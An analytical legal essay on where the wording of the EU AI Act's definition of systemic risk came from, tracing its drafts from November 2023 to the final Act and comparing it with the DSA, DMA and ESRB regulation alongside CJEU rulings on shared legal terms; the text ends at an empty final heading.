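# Where the AI Act's definition of systemic risk took its wording: the Digital Services Act, financial law and the Digital Markets Act

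## The AI Act's definition beside the older texts

The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. One chapter deals with general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" have extra duties, and Article 3(65) defines "systemic risk".

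EU lawmakers had already used the term "systemic risk" in a 2010 financial regulation and in the 2022 Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. Other parts of the AI Act's definition resemble wording in those two laws or in the Digital Markets Act, which covers the largest digital firms. A lawyer who is unsure what "significant impact" means in one EU law will naturally check its meaning in another. How far the lawyer can rely on that comparison depends first on how similar the wording is.

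### The four laws

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, sets safety and documentation rules for high-risk uses, and regulates general-purpose models themselves, whatever products they end up in. Its stated aims are a working internal market and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, governs online intermediaries, which are services that carry, store or search what other people publish. Its aim, under Article 1, is a "safe, predictable and trusted online environment". Very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, have the heaviest duties. They must assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year and take steps to reduce them.

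The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), or DMA, concerns competition, and its purpose is "contestable and fair markets". It applies to gatekeepers, firms whose app stores, search engines, operating systems and similar services other businesses need to find customers. For instance, a gatekeeper may not combine a person's data across its services without consent. Article 3, which sets the test for who is a gatekeeper, does not use the term "systemic risk".

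The oldest of the four is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which set up the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) in Frankfurt after the financial crisis. The ESRB monitors the financial system as a whole rather than individual banks, and its main tools are warnings and recommendations. The regulation's definition of systemic risk therefore sets the scope of a public body's work, whereas the AI Act's definition helps determine what a company must do.

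### Article 3(65), phrase by phrase

In ordinary words, a systemic risk under the AI Act is a danger that comes with the abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It matters for the EU market, either because the models are so widely used or because of the harm they do or may do, and it can spread through the products that contain them. This paraphrase leaves out difficulties in nearly every part of the definition.

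The definition first requires that the risk be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so an ability that was high-impact in 2024 may be ordinary in 2026. "Specific to" is also stronger than "caused by". Read literally, it excludes a danger that a much weaker model would pose just as well. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, read the wording this way, which is fair, and object to the exclusion as policy. They argue that many kinds of model can produce manipulation, discrimination and false output on a large scale, and find it unclear why such harms should count as systemic only when they come from a frontier model.

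The definition next describes the effect of the risk as "having a significant impact on the Union market", but gives no figure for what counts as significant. The Act also uses "Union market" to define placing a model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time. Recital 1, which explains the Act's purpose, uses "internal market", the usual name in EU law for the common market of the member states. It is not obvious from the text whether the drafters meant anything by the difference.

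The impact can arise in two ways, joined by "or", one of which is "due to their reach". "Their" is plural, so it cannot refer to the risk. It most naturally refers to the models, and "reach" to how widely people and businesses use them. The Act does not define reach. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, connects it with the Annex XIII criteria on a model's customer base. Palumbo also points out that a model with few customers can still pose a systemic risk under the AI Act, because capabilities count as well as reach.

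The impact may instead be due to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", meaning effects that have already happened or that a careful provider could predict. These effects must fall on "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". The first four items are familiar legal categories, and the last is a catch-all. Palumbo argues that the catch-all makes the list open in practice, although it looks closed.

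As the definition is worded, a risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, and harm to health or rights is one of the possible reasons for that impact. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, the risk would, on a literal reading, be systemic because the epidemic had a significant impact on the market. The illness and death would matter only as the cause of that impact. Palumbo doubts that this makes much difference, because a large harm to society will affect the market at least indirectly. Both the AI Act and the DSA also rest on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU make rules for the internal market. Palumbo's view seems right for an epidemic but is less clear for a slow erosion of privacy, for example, which could do serious harm with only a slight effect on trade.

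The definition ends with the words "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The value chain is the series of companies and people a model passes through. A provider trains the model, a downstream provider builds it into a system, a business or public body uses the system, and the results reach customers or citizens. A flaw in the model can turn up in every product that contains it, and "at scale" means in many of them. The definition doesn't make clear whether the risk itself must be able to spread this way or only the negative effects. If only the effects must, a risk that qualifies through reach alone need not be able to spread down the chain. A model in very wide use will usually meet the requirements for both reach and spread, so the ambiguity should affect few cases.

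### What turns on the definition

Article 51, rather than the definition in Article 3(65), governs the first step in deciding which models belong to the class of models with systemic risk. It contains two routes into the class, and both start from what the model can do. A model belongs if suitable technical tools and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities. It also belongs if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. Under the first route, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, unless shown otherwise, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (a computer's elementary calculations). The Commission can amend that number.

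The definition matters when a provider disputes its model's classification. A provider whose model has high-impact capabilities must notify the Commission within two weeks. When it does, it may argue under Article 52(2) that its model, exceptionally, "does not present, due to its specific characteristics, systemic risks". For example, a company whose model passed 10^25 operations some time ago and now trails the leading models by a wide margin could argue that nothing the model does is specific to high-impact capabilities any longer. It could also argue that hardly anyone in the EU uses the model and no serious harm is foreseeable. To answer, the Commission would have to go through Article 3(65) phrase by phrase. If it rejects the arguments, the model remains classified as a model with systemic risk.

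The definition also sets the scope of providers' duties for models with systemic risk. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The duty to assess and mitigate does not cover dangers that fall outside the definition in Article 3(65), however real they are. Providers of open-source models also lose their exemption from some of the ordinary documentation duties if their models have systemic risk.

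Article 51 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. It can fine a provider just for refusing a request for information. Only the Commission has these powers. It also supervises how very large platforms handle systemic risk under the DSA, so one authority will be applying the same term under two laws.

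The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems and changed dozens of other provisions, but it left the definition in Article 3(65) and Articles 51, 52 and 55 unchanged. The European Commission's guidelines on how it reads the rules for general-purpose models are not binding, according to its *General FAQ*, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider and the Commission may therefore disagree in good faith about what a phrase means, with a large fine at stake, and either may cite an older law in support.

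### The wording side by side

The DSA uses "systemic risk" without defining it. Article 34(1) requires very large services to assess "any systemic risks in the Union" and then lists four categories that the assessment must include. Hacker and colleagues describe the list as non-exhaustive, and Palumbo also treats it as open-ended. Comparing the AI Act with the DSA therefore means comparing a definition with a list of examples.

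The ESRB regulation does define systemic risk, but the wording has changed. The original 2010 text referred to serious consequences "for the internal market and the real economy". A 2019 amendment put the real economy first, added the real economy of a single member state, and changed "the internal market" to "the functioning of the internal market". Hacker and colleagues quote the 2010 wording. The table uses the 2019 wording, which was in force while Parliament and Council were negotiating the AI Act.

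| Phrase in AI Act, Article 3(65) | DSA, Article 34(1) | ESRB regulation, Article 2(c) | DMA, Article 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "systemic risk" | "systemic risks in the Union", without a definition | "systemic risk", with a definition | No counterpart |
| "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" | Risks "stemming from the design or functioning of their service", or from its use | "a risk of disruption in the financial system" | No counterpart |
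| "having a significant impact on the Union market" | Only "in the Union" | "serious negative consequences for the real economy" and for "the functioning of the internal market" | "a significant impact on the internal market" |
| "due to their reach" | No counterpart | No counterpart | "an important gateway for business users to reach end users" |
| "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" | "actual or foreseeable negative effects" | "the potential to have serious negative consequences" | "foreseeable", but of a firm's future market position |
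| "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole" | Fundamental rights, public security and public health, among other interests | The real economy and the internal market | No counterpart |
| "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain" | Nearest idea: the dissemination of illegal content | No counterpart | No counterpart |

The cells differ a good deal in how much they prove, and it helps to have fixed names for the degrees of likeness.

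*Same words* means that a whole phrase recurs with all its meaningful words in the same order. No full phrase of Article 3(65) meets that standard, but one in Article 52(2) of the AI Act does. This is the provision on which the company with the ageing model would rely. Article 3(5) of the DMA allows a firm that meets the gatekeeper thresholds to present "sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate that, exceptionally, although it meets" them, it is not a gatekeeper. Article 52(2) contains the same ten words, along with the five that come before them in the DMA.

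*Adapted words* means that the phrase is recognisably the same but a word has been added, removed or changed. The AI Act has "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" where the DSA has "actual or foreseeable negative effects", and "significant impact on the Union market" where the DMA has "significant impact on the internal market". A single word can matter in law, so an adapted phrase raises the question of whether the drafters changed the word in order to change the meaning.

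*A shared term only* means that the same expression appears in both texts but the surrounding wording differs. "Systemic risk" is the clearest example. The ESRB regulation defines it in terms of disruption in a financial system and the AI Act in terms of the capabilities of a kind of model, and the two definitions share almost no other wording. "Reach" is an even weaker link, because the DMA uses it as a verb for businesses finding customers, while the AI Act uses it as a noun for how far models extend. The protected interests also belong in this category. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* (Griffin, 2025) names fundamental rights, public health and security among the goals that the DSA's risk assessments serve. The AI Act's list includes all three, but they are standard categories of EU law that a drafter could have taken from almost anywhere.

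These grades measure only similarity of wording. Two laws may use the same words because one drafter copied another, or because both used the standard language of EU legislation. An idea can also pass from one field to another without its vocabulary, which matters for the table's last row. The ESRB's definition contains no word for spreading, but the AI Act's phrase "propagated at scale" sounds like a description of contagion, the spread of losses from one institution to the next, which people who know "systemic risk" from finance associate with the term.

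## How the definition changed during the negotiations

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but the earliest public draft of its definition of systemic risk dates from 28 November 2023, ten days before the negotiators reached a political deal. The definition then changed twice. The first change, on 6 December 2023, removed wording that closely resembles that of the ESRB regulation. The second, in early 2024, meant that a risk had to meet only one of two requirements instead of both.

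### Before the first draft

Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, usually settle the text of an EU law in closed negotiations called trilogues, with the Commission assisting. The Council adopted its position on the AI Act in December 2022, a few days after the launch of ChatGPT, and Parliament adopted its own in June 2023. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024), the Council wanted to regulate general-purpose AI only where it might serve high-risk uses, and providers could avoid the rules by excluding those uses in their terms. Parliament wanted duties for "foundation models" (then a common name for large general-purpose models) whatever their use. Developers would have had to reduce the risks they could foresee, both to people's health, safety and fundamental rights and to democracy, the rule of law and the environment.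 The final deal added systemic risk as a new category.

The dispute remained open after four trilogues between June and October 2023. Spain, which held the Council's rotating Presidency and negotiated on the Council's behalf, proposed stricter rules for "high-impact" models. Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* reported that several governments, including France's and Germany's, objected in November and wanted the law to focus on AI systems instead of models. On 19 November the Commission circulated a compromise that kept the tiers and introduced codes of practice for models with systemic risks.

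### The text of 28 November 2023

The first public draft of the definition is in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note in which the Presidency asked the member states' ambassadors whether they could accept a proposal for the next trilogue. The note is marked "LIMITE", which restricts its circulation. The draft defined "systemic risk at Union level" as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, "with the potential to cause serious negative impact on products, capital and services". It also covered impact on "the society as a whole" and included risks to national security, public policy and public health.

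The ESRB regulation's definition of systemic risk includes the words "with the potential to have serious negative consequences". The Presidency's draft also starts from "a risk", continues with "with the potential to", and describes the effect as "serious negative", but it has "cause" instead of "have" and "impact" instead of "consequences". By the grades used earlier, these are adapted words, and nothing in the final Article 3(65) is as close to the ESRB's text. Both texts define the same term, which also makes coincidence less likely than it would be for a stock phrase in two unrelated provisions. The borrowing is still an inference, since the note gives no source for the definition.

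The rest of the sentence looks more like internal market law. Goods, services and capital are three of the four things, along with people, that can move freely between member states under the EU treaties. Public policy, public security and public health are the usual grounds on which a state may restrict that movement. The draft seems to combine a sentence pattern from financial law with the vocabulary of free movement.

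Reach appeared outside this definition, in Article A, which set out which models would be classed as having systemic risk. A model would qualify if it had high-impact capabilities, if it had "a significant impact on the internal market due to its reach", or if the AI Office, a new body inside the Commission, decided that it was equivalent. The Presidency set a threshold for presuming each of the first two: more than 10^26 training operations for high-impact capabilities, and 10,000 registered business users in the EU for reach. A popular model could therefore have qualified on its number of business users alone, even if it was technically unremarkable.

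The figure of 10,000 business users also appears in the DMA's test for gatekeepers. The next provision in the draft, Article B, already contained what is now Article 52(2)'s rule on contesting a classification, including the wording that rule shares with the DMA. Because the impact phrase, the user threshold and the procedure for contesting the result all have counterparts in one article of the DMA, the drafters were very likely working from that law.

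At the end of the annex on general-purpose models, the Presidency added two recitals on how the AI Act and the DSA would fit together. One of them refers to the duty of very large platforms to deal with "actual or foreseeable negative effects on democratic processes". The definition of systemic risk in the same annex did not yet use this phrase from the DSA.

### The compromise of 6 December 2023

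The next version is public only because it was leaked. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) dates from 6 December, the day the final trilogue began. It kept the name "systemic risk at Union level" and the requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, but almost all the rest of the definition was new. The risk now had to have "a significant impact on the internal market due to its reach", "with actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on the interests that the final Act lists, and the definition ended with "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The proposal dropped the references to the potential for serious negative impact and to products, capital and services.

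The reach phrase came from Article A, where eleven consecutive words of it had stood eight days earlier. Article A no longer contained the test. The drafters had cut it in a hurry, leaving a provision that let the AI Office decide that a model was equivalent "to those of points a) and b)", although that provision was now itself point b). A version of the test survived in an annex, among the criteria for the Office's decisions, with "high impact" in place of "significant impact" and the 10,000 business users in an unfinished square bracket. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), which passes on a report by the news site Euractiv, also lists the number of business users among the criteria in a new annex. So the reach test no longer classified a model automatically, and its wording moved into the definition. The drafts contain no explanation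 for the move. It may have been a way of keeping reach in the law after the negotiators had given it up as a separate route to classification.

Nothing in the November definition corresponds to the phrase about negative effects. Its most likely source is the DSA. The leaked text repeats the recital with the DSA's wording, so it contains both "actual or foreseeable negative effects", in a passage about the DSA, and "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", in the definition. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of the two finished laws could provide. The word "reasonably" may have come from elsewhere in the AI Act, which uses "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as a defined term for high-risk systems.

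The list of protected interests kept "public health" and "the society as a whole" from the November wording, so the catch-all at the end of the list is older than the phrase about negative effects that now introduces it. The new list dropped "public policy" and replaced "national security" with "public security". The AI Act leaves national security to the member states, which would explain the replacement. The list also added safety and fundamental rights, both of which had been on Parliament's list of risks that developers of foundation models should reduce.

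The phrase "propagated at scale" was new too, though the idea of a value chain was not. The Council of the European Union's November text had already referred, in its provisions on codes of practice, to the ways in which systemic risks "may emerge and materialize along the AI value chain". "Propagated at scale" entered the definition just as the formula resembling the ESRB's was removed, and no public draft contains both. Even if a drafter did take the November formula from financial law, that is poor evidence that the later phrase also came from there. A new recital did mention "a chain reaction" that might affect an entire city or field of activity, so the negotiators had given some thought to one failure setting off others.

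### From January 2024 to the final Act

The final trilogue ended with a deal on 8 December, and officials spent January aligning the recitals with the agreed articles. The text leaked on 22 January. White & Case's *The pre-final text of the EU's AI Act leaked online* (2024) describes an 892-page table comparing the institutions' versions, followed by a 258-page consolidated text. Schönherr's *AI-Act Draft* (2024), a copy from an Austrian law firm, contains the draft of 21 January, in which the definition is unchanged from 6 December. Many entries in this copy carry a "Text Origin" label, which identifies the institution whose version prevailed but not any earlier law behind the wording. The definition has no label, and neither do the other definitions for general-purpose models. This is consistent with their having been written during the trilogues, although some older provisions also lack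 a label.

Within days of the leak, Belgium, which had taken over the Presidency, shared the official final compromise with the member states on 26 January, according to Sidley's *Unofficial Final Text of EU AI Act Released* (2024). The Council of the European Union's document, again titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), has the December wording in point 44d of Article 3. This confirms that the leaked definition was genuine and that the negotiators had agreed on it. The ambassadors approved the deal on 2 February, and a source told Agence Europe that there had been few last-minute changes (*AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*).

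Parliament adopted its position on 13 March 2024, by 523 votes to 46 with 49 abstentions. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), an information note dated 18 March, contains the text. Point 44d had become Article 3(65), and the definition had its present form. "Systemic risk at Union level" had changed to "systemic risk", "internal market" to "Union market", "its reach" to "their reach", and "and with" to "or due to". The four changes were therefore made between 26 January and 13 March 2024.

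Parliament's corrigendum of April 2024, a corrected version of its position, did not change the definition. Neither did the Council, which adopted the Act on 21 May, according to the preamble of the Official Journal text reproduced on Springlex (2024).

| Text | Status | Term defined | Market impact | Negative effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidency note, 28 November 2023 | Official, restricted circulation | "systemic risk at Union level" | Not in the definition; a separate test in Article A | "the potential to cause serious negative impact" |
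| Compromise text, 6 December 2023 | Leaked | "systemic risk at Union level" | "on the internal market due to its reach" | Also required ("and with"): "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" |
| Draft of 21 January 2024 | Leaked | As on 6 December | As on 6 December | As on 6 December |
| Presidency note, 26 January 2024 | Official, restricted circulation | As on 6 December | As on 6 December | As on 6 December |
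| Parliament's position, 13 March 2024 | Official | "systemic risk" | "on the Union market due to their reach" | An alternative to reach ("or due to"): the same effects |
| Corrigendum, April 2024 | Official | As on 13 March | As on 13 March | As on 13 March |
| Final Act, June 2024 | Official | As on 13 March | As on 13 March | As on 13 March |

### Why "and" became "or"

The change from "and with" to "or due to" widened the definition. Suppose a company sells a very capable model to a few dozen laboratories, and the model could help someone design a pathogen. Under the January wording, the risk needed both a significant market impact due to reach and negative effects on health or another listed interest. The company could have argued that a model with so few customers has almost no reach. Since March, foreseeable harm can take the place of reach, as long as the harm would have a significant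 impact on the market. On a literal reading, a risk that affects the market because a model is very widely used can now also qualify without harm to any listed interest.

The rewrite also had the odd effect that, in the final text, illness and death count only as causes of an impact on the market. In the January version, harm to health was a separate requirement alongside the market impact. Nothing in the drafts suggests that anyone intended this change.

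No public document explains the change, but there are two plausible explanations. The first is language editing. The Council had promised to accept the January text "subject to revision by the lawyer linguists", who check the wording and consistency of EU laws. *ToC of AI Act Final version* (2024), a guide to the Act from a research chair in Grenoble, notes that the text endorsed in February was still subject to renumbering and "linguistic interventions". Edits to the neighbouring definitions support this explanation. A general-purpose model that was "capable to competently perform" many tasks in January was "capable of competently performing" them in March. "Their reach" is a similar correction. In the November classification test, "its" referred to the model. Once the phrase moved into the definition, "its" referred grammatically to the risk, and the plural made the phrase refer to models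 again. The March text still carried a notice that legal-linguistic finalisation had not taken place, so the editing was evidently under way but incomplete. In the covering note, the Council's secretariat stated that Parliament's position reflected what the institutions had already agreed.

But replacing "and" with "or" solved a problem of substance, not grammar. Since 6 December, a model could enter the class on its capabilities alone. If the definition had still required reach, any provider of a powerful but little-used model could easily have escaped the class by contesting its classification. The new wording also fits an approach that the Commission had already published for the DSA. Kutterer describes a 2023 study on Russian disinformation in which the more dangerous the content is, the smaller the audience needed for the risk to be systemic. She mentions it as a hint of how the Commission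 might assess AI models, though she was writing before the wording changed.

The most likely explanation is that someone noticed and corrected the mismatch during the language revision. That would explain both the timing and the effect, but it is a guess.

The other two changes look more like tidying. Until 26 January the definition had the words "a significant impact on the internal market", exactly as in the DMA. Annex XIII of the final Act, which took over the criteria for Commission decisions, still has "internal market due to its reach". If the drafters had wanted "Union market" to mean something different, they would have had good reason to change the annex as well. The words "at Union level" also survive outside the definition. In the drafts they were part of the defined term, and the duty to assess and mitigate "systemic risks at Union level" repeated that term. The drafters later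 removed the words from the definition but left them in the duty, which is now in Article 55. The drafts suggest that the words are left over from the earlier term, although they now look like an additional condition.

### What is known about the drafters' sources

None of these drafts or covering notes gives a source for the definition, and no negotiator appears to have named one in public. The documents directly show that the drafters referred to the DSA in the same annex, moved the reach phrase from one provision to another, and abandoned the November formula. The claims that the formula came from the ESRB regulation, the phrase about effects from the DSA, and the reach test from the DMA are inferences from similar wording and from timing.

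Kutterer's paper, published on 12 January 2024, is the nearest thing to outside testimony. She writes that the deal "leaned on" elements of the DSA and the DMA, as well as on the substance of Parliament's position and the structure of the Council's. She compares the design of the rules. Like the DSA, the AI Act has basic duties for everyone and heavier ones for a top tier. The opportunity to contest a classification resembles the DMA's, whereas under the DSA, she points out, a company that objects to its designation has to go to court. She does not trace the individual phrases of the definition to either law.

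On finance, Kutterer notes only that "systemic risk" there largely describes ripple effects through a whole system, and that there is no common method for defining it. She does not suggest that the negotiators used a financial text. In her own view, the debate about existential risk from AI and the resemblance to the DSA's risks from online content "likely played a role".

Her paper deserves some weight because she wrote it close to the events and its comparisons are accurate when checked against the texts. But she calls it a "beta version", worked from a leaked copy of the compromise that the Presidency distributed on 7 December, and cites no negotiator or internal document for her claim about the two laws. She could not have known from that copy alone that the November formula had been replaced, and the rewording of early 2024 came after her paper.

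The most useful missing evidence is probably from the Commission. Kutterer reports that the Commission guided the agreement with material "not publicly available", and the heading of the leaked text of 6 December refers to changes from a "Commission compromise proposal v2". That proposal could show whether the new definition was already in the Commission's text or came from the Presidency in the last days before the trilogue.

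## When a meaning may pass from one EU law to another

Even if the phrase about negative effects came from the DSA, it need not mean the same thing in the AI Act. A phrase's origin is only one of the things that the Court of Justice of the European Union may consider. The Court's most useful judgments on carrying a meaning from one law to another concern football shown in pubs, radio played in a dentist's practice, second-hand software and the files of Berlin tenants.

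### How the Court reads a law

The Court starts with the wording. The EU has 24 official languages, and every language version of a law is equally authentic, so an argument from the English text alone is never fully reliable. The Court then looks at the law's purpose and its context, which includes the other articles, the recitals and sometimes related laws. It tends to avoid readings that would let people escape a rule easily. In a 2012 dispute over software licences, for instance, it read "sale" broadly because suppliers could otherwise have avoided a rule on sales by calling their contracts licences.

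*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a European Commission report on the code that helps providers comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, interprets those rules by their wording, context and purpose (literal, systematic and teleological interpretation). It counts "related law" as part of the context. Arguing from the DSA or the DMA is therefore a recognised approach, but the AI Act's own wording and purpose may outweigh such an argument.

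The Court usually treats drafting history as supporting evidence. In the football case, it used the Commission's explanatory memorandum, published with the original proposal, to confirm that a term covered showing works on a screen. It also traced a recital to an amendment by Parliament to explain what the recital excluded. Both documents were official, and the final text reflected their content. In *Antonissen* (1991), by contrast, the Court refused to rely on a declaration in the Council's minutes because the law's wording did not refer to it.

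This limits how a lawyer can use the drafts of Article 3(65). The drafts are more useful for the reach phrase, which is still in the text, than for the formula resembling the ESRB regulation, which the negotiators deleted. A provider could argue that they deleted it to reject the financial meaning, but would have no document to prove it.

### One phrase in two copyright directives

The leading case on shared terms is *Football Association Premier League and Others* (2011), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Premier League went to court after English pubs showed live matches using satellite decoder cards from other member states. Among other questions, the Court had to decide whether a publican who shows a match to customers makes a "communication to the public" of the copyright works in the broadcast. The EU's 2001 Copyright Directive requires the author's permission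 for such a communication but does not define the phrase.

The Court relied partly on a different directive, on the "related rights" of performers, record producers and broadcasters. In that directive and in an international treaty on the same subject, "communication to the public" includes making recorded sounds audible to the public. The Court concluded that the phrase covers any transmission of a protected work, whatever the technical means, and that the publican needed permission.

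The Court looked at the other directive because, under recital 20 of the Copyright Directive, the Copyright Directive is based on "principles and rules already laid down" in the earlier intellectual property directives. Given that basis, and because EU law should be unified and coherent, the Court held that the concepts in these directives "must have the same meaning" unless the legislature has expressed a different intention in a specific context.

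Under this presumption, anyone who wants a shared term to have two meanings must find a sign that the legislature wanted two. Without it, the person who wants to borrow a meaning from another law must give a reason. The Court derived the presumption from a stated link between laws in one field, but the AI Act has no recital that bases it on the principles of the DSA, the DMA or the ESRB regulation. Article 2(5) of the AI Act leaves the DSA's liability rules for online intermediaries untouched, and recital 118 connects some of the duties under the two laws, but neither goes as far as recital 20. Relying on the football case to read Article 3(65) therefore stretches the case beyond the kind of link on which the Court based the presumption.

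Five months later, in *SCF v Del Corso* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union read the same phrase differently. SCF, an Italian agency that collects royalties for record producers, wanted payment from Marco Del Corso, a Turin dentist who allegedly played the radio in his practice. Its claim depended on whether he was making a "communication to the public" under the related rights directive, which the Court had also turned to in the football case.

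The Court found that the phrase had different contexts and, to some extent, different aims in the two directives. The Copyright Directive gives authors a "preventive" right to stop a communication before it happens. The related rights directive gives performers and producers a "compensatory" right to payment after someone has used their recording. The Court inferred that the compensatory right called for an individual assessment of the user and the audience. The dentist's patients were few, and they heard the music by chance while waiting for treatment. The Court held that the dentist was not communicating to the public and owed the producers nothing, according to its press release, *Judgment in Case C-135/10* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2012).

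In the same judgment, the Court noted that each provision repeated a different international treaty almost word for word. It read the phrase in the light of those treaties because the directives' recitals showed that the lawmakers meant to implement or respect them. The origin of the wording therefore mattered, but in a case where the lawmakers had made their sources public. The Court also took criteria from its earlier cases on hotels and pubs, while observing that they came from a "rather different context". It used them to analyse the facts but did not treat the older meaning as binding.

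The regional court in Cologne then asked how to reconcile the two judgments. Reha Training, a rehabilitation centre for accident victims, had let patients watch television in two waiting rooms and a training room between June 2012 and June 2013. GEMA, the German music collecting society, billed it for royalties. The court thought that showing the broadcasts was a communication to the public and that the same criteria should apply under both directives, but it considered that the judgment in the dentist's case prevented it from ruling that way.

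In *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2016), known as *Reha Training*, the Court of Justice of the European Union returned to the presumption from the football case. It admitted that the aims of the two directives partly diverge and repeated the contrast between preventive and compensatory rights, but it found "no evidence" that the legislature had wanted "communication to the public" to have two meanings. Communicating protected works also triggered both rights, and separate criteria could have produced contradictory results. The Court therefore applied the same criteria under both directives and found a communication to the public, as reported in Wolters Kluwer's note on the judgment, *CJEU*.

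*Reha Training* is hard to reconcile with the dentist's case and deserves more weight, because the Court sat as a Grand Chamber, its larger formation for important cases, and answered the question of common criteria directly. After this judgment, a partial difference in purpose is not enough to give a term different meanings in two closely linked laws. A difference in purpose may still matter between laws without such a link. Two directives that reward different people for the same broadcast are much more closely related than a regulation on the stability of banks and markets is to one on AI models.

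### A contrary sign in the text

*UsedSoft v Oracle* (2012) is often cited for the presumption, but the Court of Justice of the European Union did not follow it in that case. Oracle sold database software, which customers downloaded in 85% of cases. The licences were non-transferable and had no time limit. UsedSoft bought licences that Oracle's customers no longer needed and resold them, and Oracle sued.

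Under the EU's Software Directive, the first sale of a copy of a program in the EU "exhausts" the copyright holder's right to control that copy's distribution, so its owner may resell it. Oracle, the Commission and several governments argued that this rule applied only to physical copies, such as a program on a disc. They relied in part on the Copyright Directive, which has its own rule on exhaustion and recitals that refer to tangible articles. The football case seems to support carrying a meaning from one directive to another in this way.

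The Court accepted that concepts in the two directives "must in principle have the same meaning". But it held that, even if the Copyright Directive covered only tangible objects, this could not affect the Software Directive, because the latter protects programs "in any form", which showed a different intention. The Copyright Directive also states that it leaves the existing rules on software intact, and the Court treated the Software Directive as the more specific law, which takes priority. Oracle's customers could therefore resell downloaded copies, provided they made their own copies unusable.

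In this case, the Court inferred a different intention from a few general words in the law it was interpreting. It did not need a statement that the legislature had considered and rejected the other directive's meaning. Small differences between the AI Act and its possible sources might therefore matter if they look deliberate. Possible examples are the word "reasonably" before "foreseeable" and the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities.

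### Borrowing through a recital

A meaning can also pass between fields of law with quite different aims if lawmakers provide for it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, caps some fines at a percentage of the worldwide turnover of an "undertaking". For the meaning of that word, Recital 150 refers to Articles 101 and 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which contain the main rules of competition law. In competition law, an undertaking is an economic unit, which may consist of several companies.

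The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C-807/21* (2023) concerned Deutsche Wohnen, a property group whose companies kept tenants' personal data, including tax and health insurance data, in an electronic archive without making sure they could erase what they no longer needed. In 2019 the Berlin data protection authority fined Deutsche Wohnen more than €14 million. German law, as the referring court described it, allowed a fine against a company only if the authority first attributed the infringement to an identified person. That court asked whether the GDPR had adopted the concept of an undertaking from competition law, so that an authority could fine the company directly.

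The Court held that the authority could fine the company directly because the GDPR makes "controllers" responsible for infringements, and controllers can be companies. Controllers are those who decide why and how personal data are processed. The competition-law concept had "no bearing" on whether an authority could impose a fine or on what conditions. It mattered only for the amount, because recital 150 used it in the "specific context" of calculating fines. The Court applied the concept in full to that calculation, reasoning that a fine must reflect the company's real economic capacity to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

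The same judgment contains a second borrowing, for which no recital called. The Court held that a fine under the GDPR requires an intentional or negligent infringement. To explain this, it cited competition cases "by analogy": a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was infringing, whether or not it knew which rule it was breaking. Nor does the management have to have known about the conduct. The Court had already derived the need for fault from the GDPR's own text and used competition law to fill in the detail. (The dispute ended in a much smaller fine. Lauwereys (2026), in *Deutsche Wohnen data fine applauded by German regulator despite big reduction*, reports that a Berlin court cut it to €900,000 in June 2026, citing the company's cooperation.)

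*ILVA* (C-383/23), decided in February 2025, concerned the rule on the amount of fines. ILVA, a Danish furniture chain that is part of a larger group, was accused of keeping the data of at least 350,000 former customers for too long. The Danish courts had to decide whether to consider the whole group's turnover or only ILVA's. The Court again applied the competition-law meaning, so the maximum fine depends on the turnover of the whole economic unit. 2B Advice's *What is a company according to the GDPR?* (2025) reports that the Court followed its existing competition case law and stressed that the GDPR should not be read in isolation.

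Article 3 of the AI Act defines "personal data" and "profiling" by reference to the GDPR's definitions, and under recital 14 "biometric data" should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. The definition of systemic risk contains no such reference. One could infer that the drafters wanted it to stand alone, but they wrote it in the last days of a negotiation and may not have thought about it. In any case, *Deutsche Wohnen* suggests that even an express reference carries a meaning over only as far as the purpose for which the lawmakers made it.

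### Consistent drafting and the risk of fines

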